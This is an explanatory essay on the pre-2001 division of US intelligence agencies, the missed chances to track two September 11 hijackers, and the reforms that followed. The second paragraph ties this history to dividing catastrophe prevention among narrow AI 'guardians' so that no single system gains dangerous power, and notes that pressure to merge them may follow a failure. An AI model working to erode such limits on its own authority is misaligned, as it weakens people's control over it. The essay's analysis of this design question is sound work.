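# How the September 11 Intelligence Failure Led to Merged Security Agencies, and What It Suggests for Divided AI Guardians

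## Which security agencies were kept apart before 2001, and why?

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist terrorist network, hijacked four airliners in the United States and killed nearly 3,000 people. Investigators later found that several government agencies had each held some information about the plotters, but nobody had combined it. Congress and President George W. Bush responded with the biggest reorganization of American security agencies since the 1940s, creating the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 and the position of Director of National Intelligence in 2004. With federal support, states and cities opened "fusion centers", where police and federal officers pool reports of threats. These agencies had worked apart for decades, largely because earlier presidents and Congresses wanted them to.

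The episode is also relevant to proposals to divide the prevention of catastrophes among several narrow AI systems, or "guardians". One might watch for engineered pandemics and another for cyberattacks, so that no single system has enough knowledge and authority to be a danger itself. Such a division might not last. After a disaster that one system had partly detected and another could have stopped, people might well want to join the two. The response to September 11 is a documented case of a government joining separate security agencies after a failure.

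### Who did what in 2001

In 2001 the United States had 13 intelligence organizations, which officials called the intelligence community. Eight were inside the Department of Defense, according to *Central Intelligence* (Warner, 2001), an official Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) history. Only the CIA was outside every policy department. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 2004 report by the 9/11 Commission, the national inquiry into the attacks, describes more fully how the organizations divided the work.

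The CIA worked abroad, recruiting spies and carrying out covert operations on the president's orders. It also wrote analysis that drew on every kind of source. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) worked inside the United States, through 56 field offices whose chiefs largely set their own priorities. The Bureau judged its people by arrests, indictments and convictions, so an agent's career gained little from long intelligence inquiries that might never reach a courtroom. In 2000 it had twice as many agents working on drug cases as on counterterrorism. Most of what it knew about al-Qaeda was held in its New York office, which ran all the bin Laden cases because it had obtained the first indictment of him.

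The technical agencies belonged to the Pentagon. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted foreign communications and broke codes. The National Reconnaissance Office built and flew the spy satellites, and the National Imagery and Mapping Agency interpreted the pictures. The Pentagon's agencies and the military services' intelligence branches together accounted for about 80 percent of US intelligence spending.

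Still other departments handled borders and airports. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) belonged to Justice, the Customs Service to the Treasury, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to Transportation. None of the three considered itself a counterterrorism agency. INS inspectors told the 9/11 Commission they had not known that the watchlist they checked passengers' names against was partly meant to catch terrorists. The FAA's "no-fly" list had 12 names, while the State Department's TIPOFF list had some 60,000 known and suspected terrorists. The FAA's longtime chief of civil aviation security testified that he first heard of TIPOFF at a Commission hearing in January 2004.

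The Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), from 1997 George Tenet, ran the CIA and nominally headed the whole intelligence community. *How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on reorganization, lists three powers that any chief executive needs and the DCI lacked: control of the money, the ability to hire and fire senior managers, and the ability to set common standards for information systems and staff. To keep intelligence spending secret, Congress hid most of it in the defense budget. The secretary of defense then passed the CIA its share and paid the NSA and the satellite agencies directly. To change what those agencies did, the DCI had to persuade either them or the president.

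George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, declared "war" on al-Qaeda in 1998, but the intelligence community hardly responded. In *September 11 and the Imperative of Reform in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Senator Richard Shelby (2002), then vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, blamed this partly on the weakness of Tenet's office and partly on his failure to fully use the powers he had.

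### Separate methods, separate secrets

Some of the separation came from the nature of the work. Recruiting a spy, breaking a cipher and flying a satellite take different people and equipment, and each agency had grown up around one such method. This did little harm during the Cold War, when the main job was to find and count Soviet tanks, missiles and other military targets, which changed slowly. An agency could collect and analyze its own material, then send the others a finished report. Analysts elsewhere seldom had to see the raw material. Officials call the resulting channels stovepipes, because information rises to the top of one agency but does not cross to the next.

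Secrecy rules reinforced the separation between agencies. Under the rule of "need to know", officials had to show a reason before they received secret information. There was good reason to limit how many people could betray a secret. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer prosecuted in 1994, had sold the names of American agents to the Soviet Union, and a number of them died as a result. But the rule only works if somebody can tell in advance who will need a given fact. That is often possible with a foreign army, but usually not with a handful of travelers whose names are scattered across intercepts and visa files. The 9/11 Commission also noted that officials risked prosecution for sharing too much but risked nothing for sharing too little.

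### Pearl Harbor and the fear of a secret police

The other root of the separation was political and goes back to a law meant to centralize intelligence. Before Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, nearly a dozen federal agencies did intelligence work, often in competition, according to the National Park Service's *Creating The OSS*. A congressional investigation concluded in 1946 that the disaster showed the need for unified command and better intelligence. President Harry Truman agreed. He believed that coordination might have prevented the attack, since in 1941 the military and the diplomats had each known things the other did not. In response, the National Security Act of 1947 created the CIA, under a director whose job was to bring the departments' intelligence together for the president.

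The same Congress was nervous about the agency it was creating. The Rockefeller Commission's *The Sources of CIA Authority*, part of a 1975 inquiry into the CIA's domestic activities, recounts the 1947 debates. Representative Clarence Brown of Ohio wanted good foreign intelligence but would not let any president have "a gestapo of his own". He asked the secretary of the navy whether the new director could look into Brown's own income tax records. Congress wrote into the Act that the CIA should have "no police, subpoena, law-enforcement powers, or internal security functions". The ban has survived every later reorganization, and the government's current description of the *Central Intelligence Agency* repeats it almost word for word.

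Institutional self-interest also helped keep the agencies apart. J. Edgar Hoover's FBI lobbied to keep domestic security for itself, and the army and navy insisted on keeping their own intelligence staffs. Warner and McDonald (2005), in *US Intelligence Community Reform Studies Since 1947*, judge that Truman had to let the departments keep their own intelligence services to get the military and the FBI to accept any central body. Fear of a secret police and the agencies' desire to protect their own powers both favored separation, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

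There was also an argument on the merits for having several agencies. Admiral Sidney Souers, who drew up the plan for the central body and became the first DCI, worried that a department with a policy to defend would read the evidence to suit it. He wanted an independent agency so that the president could check the departments' versions against another source. Warner calls the result "coordination without control", an arrangement that guaranteed friction and duplication but also some useful competition between views.

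### Abuses, and the wall

Agencies on both sides of the line between foreign and domestic work still committed abuses. In the 1970s, congressional committees under Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike exposed CIA plans to assassinate Fidel Castro and other foreign leaders. They also exposed an FBI program of covert action against domestic organizations, and eventually dissidents, that ran from 1956 to 1971. The Bureau had spied on Martin Luther King Jr. and authorized unlawful wiretaps. The share of Americans with a "highly favorable" view of the FBI fell from 84 to 37 percent. The scandal ended the Bureau's Domestic Intelligence Division, and in 1976 the attorney general issued guidelines restricting intelligence collection inside the country.

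The Church Committee wanted both stronger central leadership of the intelligence agencies and tighter limits on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for Intelligence Reorganization, 1949-2004* records that the senators wanted Congress to give the national intelligence budget to the Director of Central Intelligence instead of to the separate agencies. They also wanted legal charters for the agencies, bans on particular practices, and oversight by Congress.

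In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required a special court to approve wiretaps on foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. FISA orders followed different rules from criminal warrants, and the courts wanted to keep the police from using them as a shortcut, so they read the law to require that the "primary purpose" of a FISA tap be foreign intelligence. Justice Department lawyers concluded that prosecutors could receive briefings on what a tap produced but must not direct the tap.

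Informal arrangements were enough for about fifteen years, until the Ames prosecution. Ames's investigators had consulted prosecutors many times, and the Justice Department office that presented FISA applications feared that a judge might find the warrants had been misused and let him escape conviction. The office's acting head began to control what information passed to prosecutors. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued formal procedures, which still required sharing and set rules for how to do it.

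The way people interpreted Attorney General Janet Reno's 1995 procedures came to be known as "the wall". Much of it was caution that went beyond what the law required, and Congress had never voted for that part. The Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review made itself sole gatekeeper, a role Reno's rules had not given it, and threatened to stop taking the FBI's requests to the court if anyone objected. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that too much sharing could end a career. Agents came to believe, wrongly, that they could not share any FISA material with colleagues on criminal cases. They later extended this belief to all intelligence, including CIA and NSA reports that had nothing to do with FISA. Three separate reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that people were not sharing information as the procedures intended, and in the last days before the attacks the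 wall still kept FBI criminal investigators out of a search for two of the future hijackers.

### Half a century of proposals

Plans to strengthen central control of intelligence began almost as soon as the 1947 Act took effect. In 1971 James Schlesinger, a White House budget official and later DCI, told President Richard Nixon that costs had risen sharply without a matching gain in results. He raised the idea of a "Director of National Intelligence" who would control the whole community's budgets and staff, but recommended only a stronger DCI. A 1978 bill would have created the new post, but it ran to more than 170 pages of charters and restrictions. Some critics thought it legitimized covert action, others thought it restricted the agencies too much, and it never left committee. Stansfield Turner, who had been DCI under President Jimmy Carter, argued in 1985 that one person could not run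 both the CIA and the intelligence community.

The most serious attempt came in 1992, after the Cold War. Senator David Boren and Representative Dave McCurdy, who chaired the two intelligence committees, introduced bills to create a national intelligence director who could move money between agencies, including the Pentagon's, assign them collection tasks, and temporarily transfer their staff. The CIA would have had its own chief under the new director, and analysts from several agencies would have moved into one office. The Defense Department strongly opposed the plan, the congressional armed services committees also had concerns, and the bills failed. Congress instead passed a milder law that wrote the DCI's existing coordinating role into statute.

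Not all support for separation came from self-interest. A 1975 commission on foreign policy thought it "neither possible nor desirable" to put the Director of Central Intelligence in command of agencies outside the CIA. But Warner and McDonald examined 14 official studies of the intelligence community since 1947 and found that only four had substantial success, including the 9/11 Commission's. Studies conducted during or soon after a war did better than the rest. Warner's 2001 history, in a passage evidently written before the attacks, suggested that the existing structure would probably stay "until some crisis proves it to be in dire need of repair". Shelby put that sentence at the top of his statement about the attacks.

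### Degrees of joining, and two ways of being apart

"Consolidation" can mean anything from a shared list to a single department. All four steps below had some precedent before 2001.

| Step | What the agencies share | Example from before 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Records that each can search; staff, budgets and orders stay separate | The INS helped pay to computerize the State Department's terrorist watchlist, which had kept out 97 suspects by 1998 |
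| Joint center | A common workplace and caseload, with staff on loan | The CIA's Counterterrorist Center, opened in the mid-1980s, with FBI officers among its staff |
| Common coordinator | One official above the agencies who sets priorities and may control money | The DCI, in a weak form |
| Full merger | One organization with one chain of command | The National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which absorbed CIA and Pentagon imagery offices in 1996 |

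A government can take these steps in any order. The 1947 Act put a coordinator over agencies that went on sharing rather little data.

Agencies can also be separate in two ways. In a partition, each watches its own part of the problem without backup from the others. Telephone calls between the United States and suspected terrorist sites abroad were divided this way. The NSA had the technical means to report on communications with such sites in the Middle East. It did not ask the FISA court for warrants to collect calls to and from people in America, because its officials thought that was the FBI's job and did not want to appear to be targeting people at home. If the FBI did not intercept such a call, no other agency was listening for it.

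Redundancy means that several agencies or systems independently watch for the same thing, so that one can catch what another misses. The FAA's rules for airliners were meant to provide this through layers of intelligence about plots, screening of passenger lists, airport checkpoints, and procedures on board. On September 11 these layers kept none of the hijackers off the planes. Each layer had its own faults, but all relied on the assumption that the danger was a bomb in a suitcase or a hijacker with demands. Extra screening of suspicious passengers covered only their checked bags, checkpoint screeners allowed knives with blades under four inches, and crews had instructions to cooperate with hijackers until the plane was on the ground.

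## What did the agencies know before September 11, and where did it get stuck?

By the summer of 2001 the most senior American officials knew that al-Qaeda was preparing a large attack, but not where. By late August a few people at much lower levels knew that an al-Qaeda member was probably in the United States, but nobody connected his presence with the expected attack.

The warnings were frequent but general. Between January 20 and September 10, the president's daily intelligence briefings included more than 40 articles relating to bin Laden. When the reports named a place, it was usually overseas, and the government acted mainly there. The State Department closed the embassy in Yemen, and the Navy moved its ships out of Bahrain. The government did much less at home. On July 5, the CIA briefed the INS, the FAA, the Customs Service and others at the White House. Attendees understood that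 they could tell their superiors but not send warnings to the field. An INS official asked for a summary she could pass on but never received one.

*The System Was Blinking Red*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on the months before the attacks, describes a gap in what the agencies were looking for. The foreign intelligence agencies were looking for attacks on Americans abroad, while the domestic agencies were waiting for signs of terrorist cells already settled in the country. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it.

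According to Congress's Joint Inquiry Staff, only three of the nineteen hijackers had come to the intelligence community's attention before the attacks: Khalid al Mihdhar, Nawaf al Hazmi and Hazmi's brother Salem. All three were Saudi and were on the plane that hit the Pentagon. The agencies' handling of Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi over twenty months is the central example of information not reaching the people who needed it. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) later reconstructed the FBI's part in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006).

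### January 2000: a meeting and a visa

In late 1999 the NSA analyzed communications linked to a suspected al-Qaeda facility in the Middle East. The communications concerned three men, Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, and a planned meeting in Malaysia. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 2* records that analysts correctly guessed that Salem was Nawaf's younger brother and that the men might be "an operational cadre". The NSA sent its reports to the CIA and the FBI, including the FBI's New York office.

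The NSA did not send Nawaf's surname, though it could have worked it out from earlier intercepts in its own database. With the surname, the State Department could have found that it had issued Nawaf al Hazmi a US visa in the same city and at almost the same time as Mihdhar's. But no agency requested the name, and the NSA, which thought its job was to answer such requests, "waited to be asked", according to *Operational Management*, part of the Commission's chapter on foresight and hindsight.

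The CIA identified Khalid as Khalid al Mihdhar and obtained a copy of his passport. It contained a multiple-entry US visa, and his visa application listed New York as his destination. An FBI agent on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit, whom the DOJ OIG calls "Dwight", read this within hours and began drafting a report to the FBI at about 9:30 that morning. At about four in the afternoon, a CIA desk officer added a note saying the unit's deputy chief had instructed him to hold it for now. About a week later, Dwight asked the deputy chief whether the report was "a no go" or needed rewriting. Investigators found no reply, and the CIA never sent the report. Nobody has established why, because none of the people investigators interviewed remembered the report.

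About three hours after adding her note, the same desk officer told CIA stations abroad that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone to the FBI. The DOJ OIG found nothing to confirm this. A CIA officer had told two FBI supervisors about the Malaysia meeting, but apparently not about the visa. The FBI included the information about the meeting in a briefing for its director but did not enter it in any system an analyst could search.

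In this case the CIA had information that the FBI lacked, even though the two agencies were already working side by side. Four FBI employees were in the CIA's bin Laden unit that January, and all four opened either a cable or the draft report that mentioned the visa, though they later said they did not remember learning of it. They could not pass CIA information to the FBI without permission, even by telephone. They also had no clear job descriptions. Some CIA colleagues assumed that the FBI staff were picking out whatever the Bureau needed, but the FBI staff did not think this was their job.

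### A cable that people read "with interest"

Mihdhar reached Kuala Lumpur on January 5, 2000, and the CIA had him watched and photographed there with other suspected al-Qaeda members. On January 8 he flew to Bangkok with Hazmi and a third man. Word reached Bangkok too late for anyone to follow them from the airport. The head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit told his superiors on January 12 and 14 that officials were still tracking the men, when in fact they had lost them. On January 15 Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles, where border inspectors did not have their names on a watchlist, although Thai officials did.

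In early March the CIA's Bangkok station reported that Hazmi had taken a United Airlines flight to Los Angeles. Several people in the bin Laden unit opened the cable, and another CIA office replied that it had read the cable "with interest". Nobody told the FBI or put Hazmi on a US watchlist. The desk officer who had handled the case in January had moved on to other work when the CIA lost the trail, so no one was assigned to follow up.

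The Commission asked who had been in charge of the case. The CIA's deputy director for operations said that everyone involved was responsible. The head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit had not thought it was his job to direct the work. *Operational Management* compares the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team.

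The FBI also had an opportunity. The two men settled in San Diego under their real names, got driver's licenses and opened bank accounts, and Hazmi was listed in the telephone directory. In May 2000 they began lodging with an FBI informant. The informant's handler later testified that he had heard about two young Saudis called Nawaf and Khalid and asked for their surnames, but did not pursue the matter when he didn't get them. The informant gave conflicting accounts of what he had told the handler. The DOJ OIG found no FBI rule that required the handler to ask more or to write anything down. The first names of two quiet lodgers alone gave him little reason to do either. But a note in the files would have given the FBI a starting point when it began looking for the men in August 2001.

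### January 2001: the man in the photograph

Mihdhar left the United States in June 2000. In October, suicide bombers attacked the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen, and FBI agents from New York began hunting for "Khallad", an al-Qaeda figure who had helped direct the bombing. In early January 2001, a CIA officer showed two of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to an informant the CIA and FBI shared. The informant was 90 percent sure that one showed Khallad. Mihdhar had therefore been meeting with a man the FBI badly wanted to find. The CIA did not resume its search for Mihdhar, and the *Cole* investigators did not learn of the identification until the end of August.

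Nobody seems to have withheld this deliberately. The FBI agent responsible for the informant did not speak his languages. A CIA officer who was the agent's friend did, but he usually did not translate during the interviews. To avoid duplication, the two agencies had agreed that the CIA would write most of the reports. The CIA recorded the identification in an internal cable but left it out of the edited version sent to other agencies, and the FBI's agents wrongly believed that the edited versions contained everything of substance. The 9/11 Commission cites this as an example of how gaps arise even between people of goodwill.

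The informant had also misidentified the man in the picture, who was Hazmi. Khallad had been in Kuala Lumpur, but he was in a different photograph, which the informant never saw. The mistaken identification could still have led the FBI to the men it needed to find.

### June 11, 2001: a meeting in New York

In May a CIA official on loan to FBI headquarters, whom the Commission calls "John", reviewed old cables about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and concluded that "something bad was definitely up". But he was worried about an attack in Southeast Asia, and he did not check whether either man was in the United States. He later told the Commission that the CIA played a "zone defense", in which each officer covered a region, while the FBI followed individuals "man-to-man".

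John gave three of the photographs to an FBI headquarters analyst, "Jane", who took them to a meeting with the *Cole* investigators in New York on June 11. Together, the people at the meeting had enough information to start a search for Mihdhar.

| Who | What they knew or could look up | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|
| New York FBI agents | The importance of the suspected al-Qaeda facility in the Middle East, from their earlier work on the 1998 embassy bombings | They did not know that Mihdhar had a connection to it |
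| "Jane", FBI headquarters analyst | NSA reports that linked Mihdhar to the facility | A caveat on the reports barred her from sharing them with criminal investigators without permission |
| "Dave", CIA analyst | Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and the identification of Khallad | Nobody asked him, and he believed he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information |
| "Mary", FBI analyst on loan to the CIA | The CIA cables on all of this | She had not yet read them |

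The agents asked why somebody had taken the photographs and whether there were more. Jane did not know, and she assumed that Dave would speak up if he did. The DOJ OIG was less certain than the Commission about how much Dave had in mind that day, and he could not remember.

The caveat restricted sharing less than it appeared to. By 2001 the NSA put it on every counterterrorism report it sent to the FBI, because identifying the ones that actually came from FISA wiretaps would have caused delays. The NSA usually answered requests to share a report with criminal investigators within one to five business days. Jane did not make such a request until August 27, and the NSA agreed the next day. The FBI's New York office had already received the original reports about eighteen months earlier.

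Two days after the meeting Mihdhar obtained a new US visa. He flew to New York on July 4.

### August 2001: thirty days to respond

John asked Mary to review the Malaysia material in her free time. On July 24 she found a cable about Mihdhar's visa, and on August 21 she found the one about Hazmi's flight and saw at once what they meant. The next day she and Jane learned from immigration records that Mihdhar had entered the country again on July 4 and had apparently not left. The State Department put both men on its terrorist watchlist on August 24, more than nineteen months after the CIA had learned of Mihdhar's visa. Both men were already in the country by then, and the list was designed to stop people at the border.

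Jane called the New York office to say that a request was coming, and sent a draft on August 28. She wanted the office to start quickly, but she marked the request "routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. She told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that the case was "no bigger" than any other intelligence case. She saw Mihdhar as a possible link to the *Cole* bombing and did not suspect him of planning anything in the United States.

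One of the *Cole* agents read the request and wanted to join the search. Jane replied that criminal investigators could not take part because of the wall, the restrictions that had developed around FISA wiretaps. She also told him to get rid of his copy of the request. After talking to an FBI lawyer, she added that if colleagues found Mihdhar, no criminal agent could even be present at the interview. The agent wrote back angrily that "someday someone will die".

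The wall did not bar criminal agents from searching for Mihdhar. The FBI wanted him because of his possible connection to the *Cole*, so agents could have looked for him under the criminal case that was already open. The NSA had cleared its information for them to use. The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved was confused about the rules. Their mistake excluded the agents who knew most about al-Qaeda and had the most practice at finding suspects.

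The search went instead to a single agent who had just joined the bin Laden squad and had never run an intelligence investigation. He spent the weekend on another urgent case and began the search on September 4. The agent checked six Marriott hotels in New York because Mihdhar had written "Marriott" on his entry form. He also searched for criminal and driving records. He tried a commercial database without success, although the FBI found records of Hazmi in it after the attacks. On September 10 he drafted a request for help from the Los Angeles office, and it went out on September 11.

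The Commission thought that more people and a different approach might have found the two men. But it judged that even if the search had begun on August 23, investigators "would have needed luck as well as skill" to find them in time. If they had, they could have held both men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and the arrests alone might have derailed the plot. The Commission expected less from putting them on the watchlist in early 2000, because neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda found ways to carry on when some of its other recruits failed to get into the country.

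### Phoenix and Minneapolis

Two other leads began inside the FBI. The DOJ OIG recounts that on July 10, 2001, Special Agent Kenneth Williams in Phoenix sent a memo reporting that an "inordinate number" of people of interest to investigators were taking aviation courses in Arizona. He thought bin Laden might be sending them. He recommended that the FBI list the country's aviation schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies and seek visa information on applicants. Headquarters did none of this. The managers he had addressed did not see the memo until after the attacks, and the New York office, which also received it, took no action.

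Williams was thinking more of a bomb on board an aircraft, like the one that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, and did not predict suicide pilots. The 9/11 Commission did not believe that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but such action might have made the FBI take its next lead more seriously.

The next lead was Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who turned up at a Minnesota flight school in August. He knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The Minneapolis FBI suspected a hijacking plan, and the INS arrested him for overstaying his visa. The FBI agents wanted to search his laptop but doubted they had enough evidence for a criminal warrant. A FISA warrant required probable cause that he was working for a foreign power, which could include a terrorist group. The French linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters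 decided this was not enough. When a headquarters agent complained about the tone of the request, a Minneapolis supervisor said he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, and the headquarters agent replied that this was not going to happen.

The evidence the FBI needed for a warrant did exist. Ahmed Ressam, an al-Qaeda-trained terrorist caught in 1999 with explosives meant for Los Angeles airport, was cooperating with American investigators. He recognized Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps, but the FBI learned this only after September 11. The FBI had also asked Britain about Moussaoui in August, but the British did not treat the inquiry as a priority and learned only on September 13 that he had attended a camp. The Commission believed that either piece of information would have broken the deadlock over the warrant. An all-out investigation might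 then have reached Ramzi Binalshibh, who had sent Moussaoui money and was close to the core of the plot, but only with quick help from Germany. Publicizing the arrest might also have derailed the attack.

News of Moussaoui did pass from the FBI to the CIA, whose director, George Tenet, received a briefing on August 23 titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He considered it an FBI case and did not raise it with the White House or the FBI. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone had briefed the FBI's own acting director.

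### What a merger would and would not have changed

*Operational Management* lists ten missed "operational opportunities" between January 2000 and August 2001. Five were mainly failures to get facts about Mihdhar, Hazmi or Khallad from the CIA to the FBI. Two others happened within the CIA and two within the FBI. In the last, both agencies failed to connect the individual cases to the general warnings.

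A merger would have had the best chance of preventing those first five. In a single agency with one set of files, Dwight would not have needed the CIA's permission to tell his own bureau about the visa. The *Cole* investigators could have read their informant's full account of Khallad, and Dave would have had no reason to think he wasn't authorized to answer their questions. But much smaller changes could have fixed several of these problems, such as giving the agencies access to each other's cables or clearly requiring that anything about travel to the United States go to the FBI. The existing joint center failed partly because its members could read the information but could not pass it on.

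It is less clear that a merger would have ensured that someone took responsibility for the case. A common superior could have put one person in charge of the case and told the NSA to look up Nawaf's name. But the bin Laden unit already had a chief, and the case still lapsed there without anyone deciding to drop it.

Merging the agencies would probably not have ended the confusion over the wall, because the wall separated criminal from intelligence investigators within the FBI, who already had the same director. Removing it took a change in the rules, or a better understanding of them.

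Other failures happened among people who already had the relevant facts. The clearest example is the CIA's handling of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who was running the plot. In April 2001 the CIA began analyzing information about an al-Qaeda planner it knew only as "Mukhtar". In June it learned that Mohammed was recruiting people to travel to the United States and carry out attacks. On August 28 the bin Laden unit received a cable reporting that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar, but nobody there made the connection. Another branch of the same Counterterrorist Center was responsible for Mohammed, and that branch tracked fugitives and did not do analysis.

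The same is true of the unread Phoenix memo, the March 2000 cable about Hazmi, and the choice of an inexperienced agent for the August search. The DOJ OIG found that the FBI's lack of an effective analytical program had hurt its work on Phoenix, Moussaoui and the two hijackers. Much of this happened because al-Qaeda was a low priority. The FBI's head of counterterrorism told the Commission he wished he'd had 500 analysts studying the bin Laden threat "instead of two". Drug trafficking was still the FBI's top priority in San Diego in 2001. Al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 11, and the 9/11 Commission judged that the government had put far more effort into containing Serbia in the late 1990s than into countering al-Qaeda.

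These failures were connected, which strengthens the case for joining the agencies. The New York agents were experienced and already wanted Khallad. FBI officials told the Justice Department's inspector general that if they had known in January 2001 that he was in the Kuala Lumpur photographs, they would have pursued everyone else at the meeting. They said this after the attacks, when it was easy to say. Whether anyone could have picked out the important facts at the time is a separate dispute. Still, those agents would have had eight months to search, rather than the less than two weeks available in August.

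At the end of 1999, however, the same separate agencies shared information freely without having to be reorganized. After Jordan arrested 16 terrorists and a customs agent caught Ressam at the Canadian border, they shared it with each other and even with local police and airport managers. *Operational Management* attributes this to public alarm, first about computer failures at the millennium and then about the arrests. But during the same alert, the CIA learned of Mihdhar's visa and held back Dwight's report. Several witnesses told the DOJ OIG that the volume of information in those weeks may have led people to believe that the FBI already knew.

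## Was "failure to connect the dots" the right diagnosis?

The 9/11 Commission thought this diagnosis was too narrow. In its chapter on reorganizing the government, it noted that people often blamed the missed opportunities on poor "watchlisting", "information sharing" or "connecting the dots", but said these labels "describe the symptoms, not the disease". The underlying problem, in its view, was that nobody had been in charge. In each example it had studied, no official could draw on intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign every agency its task, follow progress and get obstacles removed.

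The commissioners regularly asked witnesses who the quarterback was, meaning the player who calls a football team's plays. They also distinguished cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and then seeks help with it, from joint action, in which people from several agencies define the problem together from the start. The Commission illustrated joint action with a hypothetical case much like Mihdhar's, in which the NSA discovers that a suspected terrorist is traveling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. A joint center works out who he is and where he might go next. It then gives the CIA tasks abroad, has Homeland Security watch the borders, brings in the FBI at home, and remains accountable for the case's progress.

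The remedy depends on the diagnosis. A shared database might be enough if the problem is scattered information, but it will do much less if nobody is in charge, because someone still has to decide what to do about its contents.

### How the label survived

Officials were using the phrase before the Commission reported. In December 2002 Shelby wrote of the intelligence community's "abject failure to 'connect the dots'". The Commission rejected the label, but later in the same chapter it wrote that without analysis of all sources together "it is not possible to 'connect the dots.'"

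That sentence proved more influential than the objection. Brookings' *9/11 and the reinvention of the US intelligence community*, a twentieth-anniversary essay, cites the page containing that sentence as evidence that a failure to connect the dots was the Commission's "overriding conclusion". In *Reflections on Readings on 9/11, Iraq WMD, and Detention and Interrogation Program* (2017), Martin Petersen, a retired CIA officer, pointed out that the words "a failure to connect the dots" appear nowhere in the report, although everyone, himself included, associates them with it. But he also wrote that the report mentions connecting dots only in that one sentence, so he too overlooked the passage that calls the label too narrow.

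People have since applied the label to cases in which agencies did share their information. On Christmas Day 2009, a Nigerian passenger, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit. President Barack Obama called this a failure "to integrate and understand the intelligence that we already had". The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) repeats the judgment that "the dots were never connected", even though analysts at the CIA and the counterterrorism center had access to the information. The committee also quotes the 9/11 Commission's chairman, Thomas Kean, who later made a simpler claim than his report had. He said that if the FBI, the CIA and the other agencies had been talking to each other, "most of us feel that the attack ...".

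Political scientist Erik Dahl, a critic of this view, suggests in the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008) that it appeals to people partly because it is reassuring. It implies that the government can stop the next attack by fixing its organization and analysis.

### Seeing the pattern afterwards

Warning of an attack is very different from solving a child's dot-to-dot puzzle, in which every dot is numbered and belongs to the picture. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the Pearl Harbor attack, showed why in 1962. In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, some of which pointed to Japanese interest in Hawaii. But the useful signals arrived among many others that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing, which she called noise. Officials expected an attack, most likely in Southeast Asia. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* quotes her remark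 that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear", while beforehand it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

The summer of 2001 was similar, with many warnings and a general expectation that the attack would come overseas. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports. The FAA's intelligence office had considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking in August 1999. It assumed that hijackers would want to bargain for the release of prisoners, and reasonably inferred that a suicide hijacking was unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain.

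Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, and a reform that corrects the last mistake can make a different one more likely. For example, if analysts warn more readily, they also raise more false alarms, and leaders who have heard many false alarms take the next warning less seriously.

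In October 2002, about a year after September 11, the intelligence community made the opposite mistake by concluding that Iraq had active programs to build weapons of mass destruction. Betts paired the two cases in *Two Faces of Intelligence Failure* (2007). According to a review of his book *Enemies of Intelligence* in The American Interest (2007), he blamed the Iraq error more on collection than on analysis. He called the conclusion "the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available". Analysts can connect the dots sensibly and still reach a false conclusion if they have too few dots.

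The 9/11 Commission took the problem of hindsight seriously, but it pointed out that intelligence officers had developed methods after Pearl Harbor for picking out signals in advance. They imagined how a surprise attack might come, listed the telltale signs, collected intelligence on those signs and prepared defenses against the worst possibilities. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not do this for aircraft used as weapons. If it had, the Commission believed, it would soon have seen that the terrorists' main difficulty was finding a suicide operative who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been on the list of signs, and someone would have been watching for reports like the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest. In the Commission's words, the old methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". The Center did set up a branch for this kind of long-range assessment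 in July 2001, but its chief did not start work until September 10.

Hindsight affects this answer too, since analysts would have had to pick aircraft from a long list of possible weapons. But several people in the government had already thought of a suicide hijacking, so putting it on the list would not have required an extraordinary guess.

### What stopped other plots

Most studies of intelligence failure begin with an attack that succeeded. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 failed plots against American targets from between 1987 and October 2010. Fifteen were actually attempted, the plotters called off nine, and in 24 cases the public record did not settle why the plot failed. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders stopped the remaining 128, including 89 planned or aimed mainly inside the United States. Dahl then examined what helped stop those 89, counting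 some plots in more than one category.

| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic plots, out of 89 |
|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents and tips from the public | 66 |
| Intercepted calls, e-mails and other online activity | 11 |
| Chance encounters with police or border officers | 8 |
| Intelligence from overseas | 7 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 |
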